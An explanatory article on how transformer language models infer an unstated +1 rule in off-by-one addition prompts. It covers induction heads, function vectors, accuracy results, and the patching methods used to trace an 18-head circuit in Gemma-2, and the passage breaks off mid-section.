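# Function induction and off-by-one addition: how transformers infer a function from examples and apply it to new inputs

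## What is off-by-one addition, and how does a transformer read examples?

Off-by-one addition is an arithmetic task for language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text by predicting one piece at a time. The model receives a few sums whose answers are one too high and then an unfinished sum, as in "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=". It could reasonably answer 6, which is the correct sum, or 7, which continues the pattern. The prompt does not mention adding one, and the number 7 does not appear in it.

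Many language models answer 7, and do so more often when the prompt has more examples. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) traced this behaviour to a group of components inside the models. They named the mechanism function induction, in which the model infers a function from the examples, rather than a word or number to copy, and applies it to a new input.

### An addition with a hidden second step

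Ye and colleagues write tasks of this kind as z = f(g(x)), where x is the pair of numbers in the question, g is ordinary addition, and f is the unstated step, f(y) = y + 1. For 3+3, g gives 6 and f turns the 6 into 7. If f adds some other number k, the task is off-by-k addition, and if f returns its input unchanged, the task is ordinary addition. Ordinary and off-by-one addition differ only in f, so it is easy to build prompts in pairs. The base prompt is "1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=" and the contrast prompt is "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=". The questions are the same in both, so any change in the model's final answer comes from the example answers.

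The formula describes the task, but not necessarily how the model does it. A program could compute a + b + 1 in a single operation, without ever computing the ordinary sum, and in principle a language model could too. We can only find out whether it does by examining the model's internals.

The two examples "1+1=3, 2+2=5" also fit more than one rule, since both "add the numbers, then add one" and "double the first number, then add one" give these answers. The prompts in the experiments include sums of two different numbers, which removes most of this ambiguity. One prompt lists 4+3=8, 3+2=6, 6+0=7 and 3+3=7, then ends with 1+0, for which the correct answer under the off-by-one rule is 2.

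Wrong sums help separate generalisation from recall. A model that completes "3+3=" with 6 may have calculated the answer or memorised it in training, and the answer alone doesn't show which. In off-by-one addition, stored arithmetic still gives 6. To answer 7, a model has to pick up the extra step from the prompt or copy the 7 from an earlier example. Ye and colleagues ruled out copying in their main evaluation by making sure that the correct test answer never appeared among the example answers.

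Ye and colleagues call off-by-one addition "likely unseen or highly underrepresented" in the models' training data, but this is a guess about very large text collections. They also suggest that puzzles and riddles in those collections might have helped the mechanism to form. The task is best thought of as an unfamiliar combination of familiar parts. Any of these models can add one to a number, but it has to work out from the prompt that it should do so after the sum.

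In-context learning means working out a task from the prompt, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers set by training). Each worked example in the prompt is called a shot. Sometimes one shot is enough. In the slides for their ICLR 2026 conference talk, Ye, Ren and Jia (2026) show Llama 3, a model from Meta, completing "1+1=3, 2+2=" with 5. In-context learning also has a second meaning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use it for a model's general tendency to predict the 500th token of a text better than the 50th, whether or not the text contains a task. They add that some researchers call this "metalearning", which implies the stronger claim that the model learns a new ability from the prompt. That claim is disputed, because the model may only be locating an ability it already has.

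### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or symbols. For example, "1+1=3" becomes five tokens. Models differ in how they split larger numbers: Google's Gemma-2 splits 123 into three tokens, while Llama 3 uses a single token for every number below 1000. Both use one token for a single digit, and most of the work on the mechanism uses numbers from 0 to 9.

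Each token becomes a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers depending on the size of the model. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and one feed-forward layer (also known as an MLP), and all of these work by addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the update at each layer in essentially this form:

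new vector = old vector + outputs of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward layer

The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything that the heads and feed-forward layers have added at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases much of its analysis on this fact. Because the vector is a sum, a researcher can remove one head's contribution, or replace it with a different one, and observe what happens to the answer. Whatever a component adds also stays in the stream for later layers to use, unless a later component cancels it.

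After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The model turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. If the logit of 7 is one unit higher than the logit of 6, then 7 is about 2.7 times as probable. Whether the model adds normally or off by one depends on these two logits at the last "=".

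Only attention heads can move information between positions, and they move it only forwards, from earlier tokens to later ones. In "1+1=3", the vector at the "3" can take in information from the "=", but not the other way round. The model can therefore form its ordinary guess about a sum at the "=", but any sign that the guess was wrong can appear only at the answer token or later.

A head moves information in a few steps. At every position it multiplies the residual stream by three matrices to get three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. To decide how much position t takes from an earlier position s, the head computes the dot product of the query at t with the key at s, which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. It rescales these scores and converts them into weights A(t,s) that add up to 1. Then it averages the values with those weights, and a fourth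 matrix, the output matrix W, converts the average into something it can add to the stream at t:

output at t = W × [sum over s of A(t,s) × value at s]

Elhage and colleagues stress that an attention head's computation has two separable parts. The query and key determine which positions the head takes information from, while the value and output matrices determine what information it takes. A head may therefore put all its attention on the answer "3" in an example and still write something other than "3" into the residual stream, so a map of where it attends only partly explains what it does.

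A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to fetch must still put its weight somewhere. That weight often goes to a special marker at the start of the text, and researchers usually interpret this as the head doing almost nothing.

The same arithmetic gives an exact expression for what the examples contribute to a head. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, split the weighted average into the part from the example tokens and the part from all other tokens:

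u = w × u′ + b

Here u is the head's averaged value when it can attend to the examples, and u′ is what the average would be if the examples were masked. The number w is the share of attention left for the other tokens, and b is the weighted sum of the values at the example tokens. If a head puts 30% of its attention on the examples, w is 0.7. The examples therefore shrink the average the head would have produced without them and add their own weighted values. The equation covers only what this head reads directly from the examples. Heads in earlier layers may already have moved information from the examples into the other positions.

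A feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It expands the vector at that position, applies a nonlinear function, shrinks the result back to the original size and adds it to the stream. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour in which attention heads route and combine information, while feed-forward layers transform it and retrieve stored facts.

The 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2 has 42 layers with 16 heads each, or 672 heads. The usual notation gives the layer number and then the head number, so H39.7 is head 7 in layer 39.

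### The induction head, and why copying cannot give 7

The best-understood way transformers use earlier text is by copying from it with a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that together produce one behaviour. The copying circuit consists of two heads in different layers. Elhage and colleagues found it in a very small transformer and called the second head an induction head.

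Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and later A comes up again: [A][B]…[A]. The circuit predicts B, in two steps.

1. At the position of B, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before, which is A. It writes a record of this into the residual stream at B. The vector there now encodes both "this is B" and "A came before".
2. At the second A, the induction head in a later layer forms a query from the current token, A. Its keys come from the records that the previous-token head wrote, so the best match is the position that had A before it. That is the position of B. The head attends there, copies B, and the logit of B goes up.

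Ye and colleagues illustrate this with a text about an imaginary model named "Llama 0". The previous-token head records at the "0" that "Llama" came before it. When "Llama" appears again some sentences later, the induction head finds that record and makes "0" more likely as the next token.

Elhage and colleagues describe an induction head's keys as shifted one token back, so the head matches on what preceded a token and then copies the token itself. This shift requires more than one layer. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), B and the second A initially share no information, so an earlier layer has to bring A's identity to B before a later layer can find B.

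Induction heads use an algorithm rather than a table of stored word pairs. Elhage and colleagues gave their model sequences of random tokens, repeated several times, so that knowing which words usually follow others would not help. The induction heads still attended to the right places.

In the prompt "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", the current token is the last "=". The two earlier "=" tokens are followed by 3 and 5, so an induction head raises the logits of 3 and 5, but the correct answer is 7. A stricter match does not help, because "3+3=" has not occurred before. More examples do not help either, because they only add more tokens to copy, and the right answer is never among them. Copying also fails on the base prompt, where it would promote 2 and 4 when the answer is 6. The model must therefore do some calculation to produce the 7.

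Olsson and colleagues proposed a looser version of the induction head that comes closer to explaining off-by-one addition. It completes [A*][B*]…[A] with B, where A* only resembles A and B* only resembles B. They found heads that do this in translation, matching the current word to its counterpart in another language and outputting a translation of the word that followed that counterpart, so the output need not be a token from the prompt. But resemblance is too vague for arithmetic. The number 5 resembles 4 and 6 as much as it resembles 7, and the scheme doesn't specify how far to shift or from what number. Ye and colleagues explain that an ordinary induction head infers a constant function, which outputs B for any input, whereas off-by-one addition requires f(x) = x + 1. To infer this function, the model has to relate the 5 given in the example to the 4 it would have produced.

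### Function vectors

Two groups showed in 2023 that a model can condense its examples into a vector that represents the task, now called a function vector or task vector. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", to which the model answers "Yellow". They ran the examples with an irrelevant last word, saved the residual stream at the final arrow partway through the layers, and inserted it into a second run that contained only the new word and an arrow. Across 18 simple tasks, the second run kept about 80–90% of the models' accuracy with examples in the prompt. With neither examples nor the vector, accuracy was 10–20%. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, studied individual attention heads. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task,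 picked the few heads whose outputs best restored the right answer when the examples had shuffled labels, and defined the function vector as the sum of those heads' average outputs. In the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, adding this vector to prompts without examples raised average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms and capital cities, from 5.5% to 57.5%.

The same function vector leads to a different output for each new input, which copying cannot do. The vector does not itself contain the answers. Todd and colleagues found that it works when added in the early and middle layers but loses most of its effect in the late ones, which suggests that it triggers a computation carried out by later layers.

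The heads that supply function vectors attend mostly to the example answers, much as induction heads would. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, report that the two kinds of head are distinct but correlated. Xiong and colleagues summarise the same work as showing that function-vector heads, rather than induction heads, contribute most to a model's performance when it does a task from a few examples. That weakens the broader hypothesis of Olsson and colleagues that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. Their evidence for the largest models was correlational, as they acknowledged. The two results do not contradict each other outright, because Olsson and colleagues measured how prediction improves along a text, not how well a model does on tasks.

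Off-by-one addition is a harder case for this idea than antonyms or capitals. Hendel and colleagues studied only simple tasks with one-token answers and left open whether their account extends to arithmetic reasoning. They also did not explain how the vector forms, which *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) still described as poorly understood two years later. Xiong and colleagues report that fixed vectors work well on simple mappings but fall short where the output depends on the details of the input. In off-by-one addition, the +1 has to act on a sum that the model computes separately for each question.

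### Large ready-made models and small purpose-built ones

Research on these mechanisms uses two very different kinds of model. Ye and colleagues found their circuit in general-purpose models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which other organisations had trained on huge amounts of text. They found it first in Gemma-2 (9B), then in Llama-3 (8B), Llama-2 (7B) and Mistral-v0.1 (7B). These models can do the task, but nobody can rerun their training on different data.

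Other studies train tiny transformers from scratch on artificial data. The model in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* has two layers with one attention head each and no feed-forward layers. Researchers can control all of the input to a model this small and follow a circuit as it forms, but a large model may use a different circuit.

Ye and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on a mixture of ordinary and off-by-one addition, but it did not learn to tell from the examples which kind a prompt used. Their circuit is therefore a finding about large pretrained models, and the small models give only indirect evidence about how it might arise.

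## How well do language models pick up the extra +1?

Before looking for a mechanism, Ye and colleagues measured how often models get off-by-one addition right. They tested Gemma-2, Llama-3, Llama-2 and Mistral-v0.1, the four models in which they later found the circuit, along with Qwen-2.5 (7B) from Alibaba and Phi-4 (14B) from Microsoft. Each of the 100 test prompts had up to 32 worked examples and one unfinished sum, and all the numbers, including the answers, were between 0 and 999. The models had to answer immediately after the last "=", without writing any steps.

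A model that ignored the examples and added normally would score 0%, and a random guess among a thousand numbers would almost never be correct. Any accuracy well above zero therefore means the examples changed what the model did.

Ye and colleagues chose the examples at random but excluded any with the same answer as the test sum, so copying a whole answer is always wrong. This also prevents the model from reusing a single pairing. If the test sum were 2+4, the example 3+3=7 would show that 6 becomes 7, and the model could answer correctly without inferring anything about other numbers. Sums with the same ordinary answer also have the same off-by-one answer, so the restriction removes all such examples. The model therefore has to apply to 6 a change it has seen only in sums with other ordinary answers.

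### Accuracy by number of examples

All six models improve with more examples. On numbers up to 999, Llama-3 and Phi-4 are nearly perfect with eight examples. On one-digit numbers, Gemma-2 gets 33% right with four examples and 86% with sixteen. Llama-2 is much weaker, with 6% on one-digit numbers. Ye and colleagues call all six models' performance "non-trivial", but this overstates Llama-2's result on one-digit numbers, since picking one of the ten digits at random would give about 10%.

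Ye and colleagues also counted how often the models gave the ordinary answer to an off-by-one prompt. This share falls steadily as the number of examples rises, so the altered answers replace the ordinary ones. But the two shares do not add up to 100%, because the models sometimes give a number that is neither. A model that completes "3+3=" with 6 has not applied the extra step, while one that answers 8 may have noticed that the examples are unusual but made the wrong correction.

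Even when Gemma-2 does the task well, the altered answer has a fairly small lead over the ordinary one. With sixteen ordinary examples, the ordinary answer's logit is 7.17 higher than the altered answer's, which makes the ordinary answer about 1,300 times as probable. With sixteen off-by-one examples, the altered answer's logit is 1.26 higher, which makes it only about 3.5 times as probable. The off-by-one examples therefore shift the difference by 8.43 logits, but 7.17 of that only offsets the lead the ordinary answer had with ordinary examples.

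Not all arithmetic prompts show this steady gain from extra examples. In *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025) gave ordinary problems with three numbers to Pythia, an older model with 12 billion parameters. One worked example raised its accuracy from 28.3% to 52.1%, but further examples did not help.

Polyakov and colleagues then took the problems that Pythia solved with the example but not without it, and changed the example's answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 37.4% when the answer was a wrong number, and to 30.6% when it was right but in a different format, such as "six" instead of "6". A random symbol reduced accuracy to zero. They conclude that consistent format matters more than correctness, although the gap between 37.4% and 30.6% is not large.

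Perhaps one example is enough for ordinary arithmetic because it mainly shows the model what kind of answer to produce. In off-by-one addition, the model also has to infer a rule that conflicts with the addition it has already learned. A single wrong sum could be a mistake, while several sums that are wrong by the same amount make a rule likely. This would explain why more examples keep helping, but the two studies used different models and problems, so the comparison is only suggestive.

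### Does copying help?

To find out how much the ban on repeated answers matters, Ye and colleagues also ran the test without it, and with at least one example that had the same answer as the test sum. Mistral and Gemma-2 were more accurate when the answer was among the examples than when it was banned.

Ye and colleagues think this may mean that Mistral and Gemma-2 rely more on copying than on function induction, but add that the question needs more rigorous analysis. The result itself supports only the weaker conclusion that both models benefit from having the answer in the prompt. They can still do the task without it, so copying can't be all they do. Some of the benefit may also come from something other than copying, because an example with the same answer shows how that particular sum changes.

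The issue matters most for small numbers. With sums up to 999, 32 random examples would seldom contain the test answer anyway. With one-digit answers, there are only ten possibilities, so sixteen random examples would usually include the right one. Ye and colleagues also did most of their work on the mechanism using Gemma-2 on one-digit numbers, so an unrestricted test there would have mixed two abilities.

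### Number range and tokenisation

Ye and colleagues repeated the test with numbers up to 9 and up to 99. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 get worse as the range grows, while the other four models perform about equally well on all three ranges. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 both split numbers into single digits. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports the same for the Qwen and Gemma models it covers.

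A model with whole-number tokens predicts 483 in one step, just as it predicts 7. A model that works in digits has to make three predictions in a row, and a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong. How many digits the +1 changes depends on the ordinary sum. If that sum is 482, adding one changes only the last digit, so the model can write 4 and 8 as in normal addition. If it is 499, the answer is 500, and the model has to take the +1 into account from the first digit.

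Ye and colleagues did not test whether splitting numbers into digits is why Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 get worse as the range grows. It may be part of the explanation, but it is probably not all of it. In later experiments they used only one-digit numbers for Mistral and Llama-2, citing tokenisation. That suggests that these two models also split large numbers, yet their accuracy did not fall as the range grew.

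It also makes the ban on repeated answers less strict for large numbers. If the correct answer is 483 and an example has the answer 471, a model that processes numbers digit by digit can still copy the 4. This probably matters little, because the extra +1 usually leaves the first digits unchanged, so the model could get them by adding normally.

### Adding numbers other than one

To see whether models can infer offsets other than +1, Ye and colleagues tested Gemma-2 and Llama-3 on off-by-k addition, with 32 examples per prompt and every offset from −10 to 10 except zero. Both models do worse as the offset gets further from zero in either direction, and Llama-3 generally does better than Gemma-2.

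A person who had worked out the rule would find +7 only slightly harder than +1. They would subtract the ordinary sum from the given answer in one example, check the difference against another example, and add it to the new sum. The models do worse at larger offsets, which suggests that they use a less general method that works best for small shifts. The experiment doesn't prove this, because it doesn't show whether a model failed to find the offset or failed to add it.

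Gemma-2 departs from the trend by doing well at +10 and −10. Ye and colleagues suggest that this may be because it splits numbers into single-digit tokens. Adding 10 leaves the last digit unchanged and usually raises the tens digit by one, so for Gemma-2 off-by-ten addition is much like off-by-one addition in a different column.

Gemma-2 is also usually better at even offsets than at odd ones. An even offset doesn't change whether the sum is odd or even, so the model has one less property of the answer to change. Ye and colleagues report the pattern without explaining it.

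### Other tests of altered arithmetic

Researchers had used altered arithmetic before, mainly to find out whether models calculate or recall. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly, but later work found that models did better on numbers common in their training text, which suggested memorisation. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, therefore asked models for two-digit sums in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. In base 9, for example, the digits run from 0 to 8, so 75+48 is 134 instead of the ordinary 123.

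Wu and colleagues chose two fairly common bases, 8 and 16, and two uncommon ones, 9 and 11, to see whether familiarity mattered. They separately checked whether each model knew the order of numbers in each base, to distinguish a failure to calculate from a failure to understand the notation. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) summarises their finding as a consistent and substantial drop in performance on altered tasks, even though the models understood the instructions.

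The results on off-by-one addition look more favourable, but the two tests require different things. Wu and colleagues told the models the rule, whereas in off-by-one addition the models have to infer it. However, the correction to the ordinary sum is always the same in off-by-one addition, while in another base it depends on whether the digits carry. The models could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other.

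More recent tests have mostly continued to state the rule, and many use reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models addition problems with one to ten digits in base 10 and base 7, with 32 attempts at each problem. In base 10, every model solved every problem at least once.

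Base 7 was harder for the smallest model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters. It got three-digit sums right 8% of the time on the first attempt, but solved 98% of them at least once in 32 attempts. Although the prompt explained how to carry in base 7, the model could not follow the rule reliably.

When models get such problems wrong, they sometimes give the ordinary answer. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reuses the prompt from Wu and colleagues and prints several replies to a question asking for 66+50 in base 7. One reply gives 116, the ordinary decimal sum, and others work through the problem and reach the correct answer, 146.

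*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar tendency to give familiar answers in two models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. On questions with rules that contradict what is normally true, accuracy dropped from 74.8% to 41.2% for the model with 7 billion parameters and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the one with 3 billion.

A small demonstration in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) is closer to off-by-one addition, because the model has to infer the rule from examples. The prompt contains the examples "7 - 4 = 11" and "5 - 2 = 7", followed by the problem 8 - 3. GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro all answered 11, as if the minus sign meant plus, while the older GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 5. But this was a single question, and 11 is also the answer to the first example, so the models could have copied it.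 A problem whose answer didn't appear in the examples would have ruled that out.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the off-by-one test on models from 2025 or 2026. The accuracy figures are for models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Most are base models, which are trained to continue text but not trained further as assistants. Ye and colleagues note that the more recent models they tested, such as Llama-3 and Phi-4, do best. But Phi-4 is also the largest of the six and Llama-3 uses whole-number tokens, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement comes from newer training.

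## How can one find the parts of a model that supply the +1?

Any of Gemma-2's 672 attention heads and 42 feed-forward layers could help turn a 6 into a 7. Ye and colleagues used three techniques to find the ones that do. The logit lens roughly shows which layers change the answer. Activation patching shows which positions and components the change depends on, and path patching traces how one component affects another.

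### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

A model normally converts the residual stream into logits only after its last layer, by rescaling it and then applying the output matrix. The logit lens applies these same steps to the vector from an earlier layer. The result is roughly what the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers.

Ye and colleagues did this for 100 prompts with sixteen examples each, once with ordinary answers and once with off-by-one answers. They recorded the logits of the ordinary and the altered answer at each layer. The logits in the two conditions start to differ clearly after about layer 25. After layer 38, the altered answer's logit rises sharply relative to the ordinary answer's, but only with off-by-one examples.

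Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that Gemma-2 does standard addition in its early layers and applies the +1 in its late ones. The evidence is fairly good for the late +1 but weaker for the early addition. As Barez and colleagues explain, the output matrix is suited to vectors in the format of the last layer, and earlier layers may organise their information differently. If the curves look alike before layer 25, the model may not have used the altered answers yet, or the logit lens may miss the difference.

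Barez and colleagues also point out that the logit lens gives only correlational evidence. A number that researchers can recover from a layer may not affect what the model does next. To find out what the answer depends on, they have to change something inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

### Swapping activations between two runs

An activation is the output of a component, or the state of the residual stream, on a particular prompt. In activation patching, a researcher replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The researcher saves the activations from the first prompt, then runs the second prompt and replaces one of its activations with the saved one. If the answer moves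 towards "Paris", the saved activation carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

The choice of prompts determines what activation patching can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these prompts reveals components that respond to the person's name, but not components that make the answer a country, because those do the same thing in both runs.

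The base and contrast prompts both end with "3+3=", so a head that only reads the two 3s gives the same output in both runs, and swapping that output has no effect. Swapping therefore picks out only the components that respond to the altered answers. Setting a head's output to zero would be less informative, because the model might then also fail at ordinary addition.

Ye and colleagues patched activations from the base run into the contrast run, using 100 prompts with four examples each. The inputs to the two runs differ only at the example answers, but the model makes its prediction at the last "=", so information about the altered answers has to move between these positions. Patching at different layers and positions shows roughly where this happens. Layers 35 and 38 stood out at the example answers, and layers 32, 36 and 39 at the last "=". When they patched single heads, several heads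 in these layers stood out, along with one in layer 25.

A head can use only what earlier layers wrote, which limits how these parts can be connected. A head in layer 39 can use what layer 38 wrote at the example answers, but heads in layers 36 and 32 can't. So these parts probably don't supply the +1 through a single chain.

Ordinary activation patching cannot show which connections the model uses, because the swapped activation affects everything that comes after it. If swapping the activation of a head in layer 32 changes the answer, that head may have affected the output directly or through a head in layer 36.

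### Restricting a swap to one target

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) developed path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* to study how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The method separates direct effects from indirect ones. Each test measures the effect of one head, the sender, on one target. For off-by-one addition, the method works as follows.

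1. Run the model on the base prompt and the contrast prompt, and save the activations from both runs.
2. Run the contrast prompt again, but replace the sender's output with its output from the base run. Hold all the other heads at their saved contrast values, so that the change can't travel through them.
3. Record what reaches the target. The target can be the final residual stream, which produces the logits, or an input to a later head, such as its value.
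4. Run the contrast prompt once more, replacing only the target with what step 3 recorded. Let everything after the target run normally.
5. Compare the logits of 6 and 7 with those from the unmodified contrast run.

In step 2, Wang and colleagues recompute the feed-forward layers instead of holding them fixed. A "direct" path therefore avoids other attention heads but may pass through feed-forward layers. If a head writes a signal that a later feed-forward layer turns into a higher logit for 7, the method attributes the whole effect to the head.

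### Measuring the effect

Ye and colleagues measure the model's preference by the difference between two logits. For a prompt that ends with "3+3=", this is:

F = logit(6) − logit(7)

F is positive when the model prefers the ordinary answer and negative when it prefers the altered one. They then express the effect of a swap as a relative logit difference:

r = [F(patched) − F(contrast)] / [F(contrast) − F(base)]

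If the swap has no effect, r is 0%. If it fully restores the model's preference on the base prompt, r is −100%. A positive r means the swap strengthened the altered answer, so the head had been suppressing the +1.

Gemma-2's F averages 7.17 on base prompts and −1.26 on contrast prompts, so the denominator is −1.26 − 7.17 = −8.43. One of the most influential heads, H39.7, has an r of −27% when the target is the output. With these averages, the swap would change F to −1.26 + (−0.27 × −8.43), or about 1.02. The table shows what this and other values of r would mean.

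| r | F after the swap | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.26 | 7, about 3.5 times as probable as 6 |
| −15% | 0.00 | neither |
| −27% | 1.02 | 6, about 2.8 times as probable as 7 |
| −100% | 7.17 | 6, about 1,300 times as probable as 7 |

These figures are only illustrative. The averages come from evaluating the finished circuit with sixteen examples per prompt, while the search that gave −27% used four to save computing time. With four examples, Gemma-2 gets most one-digit problems wrong, so on many search prompts it had not switched to the altered answer in the first place.

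The search could still work because a head that makes 7 somewhat more likely changes F even if 6 remains the model's top answer. Such a head would often leave accuracy unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust logit differences more than other measures for this reason, and because heads add their outputs to the residual stream, which makes their effects on logits roughly additive.

However, they warn that a logit difference can change because one answer's logit rose or because the other's fell. A swap that merely damaged the model, leaving it with no preference between 6 and 7, would bring F to zero. With the averages above, r would then be −15%, even though the model had not gone back to ordinary addition. They therefore recommend checking the two logits separately. Swapping in activations from a very similar prompt is also less likely to cause such damage than setting activations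 to zero.

### Searching backwards from the answer

Ye and colleagues report that testing every head against one target takes about two hours with 100 four-example prompts on one 48 GB GPU. That is about eleven seconds per head. Gemma-2 has 220,416 pairs of heads in different layers, so testing them all at this speed would take almost four weeks. Testing the query, key and value of the later head in each pair separately would triple that time.

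Wang and colleagues avoided such a search by working backwards from the output, and Ye and colleagues later used the same method. With the output logits as the target, Ye and colleagues found ten heads with an r above 2% or below −2%. Four of these heads are in the last two layers and attend mostly to the current token, and the other six attend to the example answers.

Ye and colleagues then used the values of these heads as targets and found that the six heads affect the output partly through the four late ones. To learn where the six get their information, they searched for heads that affect their values. Three stood out for H39.7, and repeating the search for the other five brought this group to eight. Further searches found no new heads with a significant effect, so they stopped with 18 heads in all.

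Ye and colleagues chose the 2% threshold to keep the number of heads manageable. With the averages above, it corresponds to a change in F of only about 0.17. Wang and colleagues also used 2% at one point in their search and called the choice arbitrary. In a later check, Ye and colleagues found seven heads below the threshold that noticeably affect how well the circuit works, three of which have a direct effect of less than 1%. In Llama-2, by contrast, one head reached 2.12% but did not attend to the expected positions, and they dismissed it as noise.

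A backward search can also miss whole branches, because it doesn't trace the earlier heads that feed a head below the threshold. If twenty heads each contributed 1%, the search would find none of them, although together they might matter almost as much as H39.7.

Barez and colleagues describe two faster methods. Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) works backwards through the model and removes each connection whose effect falls below a threshold, but it still needs a separate run for every connection. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of each connection by multiplying the difference between its activations on the two prompts by the gradient, a measure of how sensitive the output is to a small change there. It scores all the connections with only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, but the estimates can be wrong when effects are nonlinear or when components interact.

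### What the search can miss

Ye and colleagues copied activations only from the base run into the contrast run. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching in this direction tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, not whether it is sufficient. If the +1 needs two heads, replacing either one's activations breaks it, and the search finds both. But if either head is enough on its own, replacing one head's activations may change little, and the search can miss both.

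When Wang and colleagues disabled all three of the main heads that copy the right name to the output in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They found these backup heads only by repeating path patching with the main heads disabled. Strong backups seem unlikely in Gemma-2's case, because the model stops adding the extra one when Ye and colleagues disable the six heads that attend to the example answers.

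Another limitation is that path patching tests one sender at a time. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask whether a head's measured effect stays the same when an earlier head changes. Swapping one component at a time generally can't determine this, because two explanations may imply the same results whenever a single component changes but different results when two change independently.

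Kadu and colleagues calculated how much one-at-a-time swaps miss in an idealised case, where the components affect one another linearly and the candidate explanations are polynomials of degree three or lower. The swaps leave 30% of the dimensions of this set of explanations untested with two components, and 71.4% with five. In the GPT-2 small circuit, though, the researchers found little interaction between components. In the median run, changing an earlier head altered a later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size. They have not tested the off-by-one circuit, so it is safer not to add up the r values of its heads as if they were independent.

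The largest gap is the feed-forward layers. Activation patching showed that they have important effects at some positions, but Ye and colleagues traced only attention heads and left the feed-forward layers to future work. They suggest that the heads may write the +1 into the residual stream and that later layers, including feed-forward ones, carry it out. Testing feed-forward layers one at a time might not show what they do. Wang and colleagues found that disabling any single feed-forward layer after the first in GPT-2 small did little harm, but disabling all of those layers together left the model unable to do the task they were studying.

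## How does the +1 get from the examples to the new sum?

The 18 heads that Ye and colleagues found in Gemma-2 form three groups, which act at different positions in the prompt and attend to different tokens.

| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they attend to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token (PT) heads | H29.5, H31.4, H31.5, H35.9, H35.14, H38.6, H38.7, H38.9 | each example answer | the "=" just before it |
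| Function induction (FI) heads | H25.13, H32.1, H32.6, H36.7, H39.7, H39.12 | the final "=" | the example answers |
| Consolidation heads | H40.11, H40.12, H41.4, H41.5 | the final "=" | the current token and the start marker |

Ye and colleagues based the function induction hypothesis on these attention patterns and the patching results. For the prompt "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", the hypothesis is as follows.

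1. At the first "=", the early layers work out the ordinary sum, so the vector there encodes a draft answer, 2. At the second "=", the draft is 4.
2. The prompt continues with 3 instead of 2. At the position of the 3, the PT heads attend back to the "=" and record in the residual stream that the answer differs from the draft. They do the same at the 5.
3. At the final "=", the early layers draft a 6.
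4. The FI heads at the final "=" attend to the 3 and the 5, retrieve what the PT heads recorded there, and write the function f(x) = x + 1 into the stream.
5. The consolidation heads bring together the draft and the +1, and the model settles on 6 or 7.

In their conference slides, Ye and colleagues summarize what the PT heads record as "Something is weird at '='". They label the whole diagram "Our hypothesis", which is accurate because their experiments support some of these steps much better than others.

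Ye and colleagues traced the route by path patching, so it is well supported, but this method doesn't show what information the route carries. The evidence for the drafts in steps 1 and 3 comes mainly from the logit lens, which is unreliable in early layers, and the recorded difference in step 2 is an interpretation.

### What do the previous-token heads record?

The idea that the PT heads register a discrepancy is the least certain part of the hypothesis. That would require them to compare each answer with its draft, but the swaps show only that the heads' output depends on the altered answers and affects the result.

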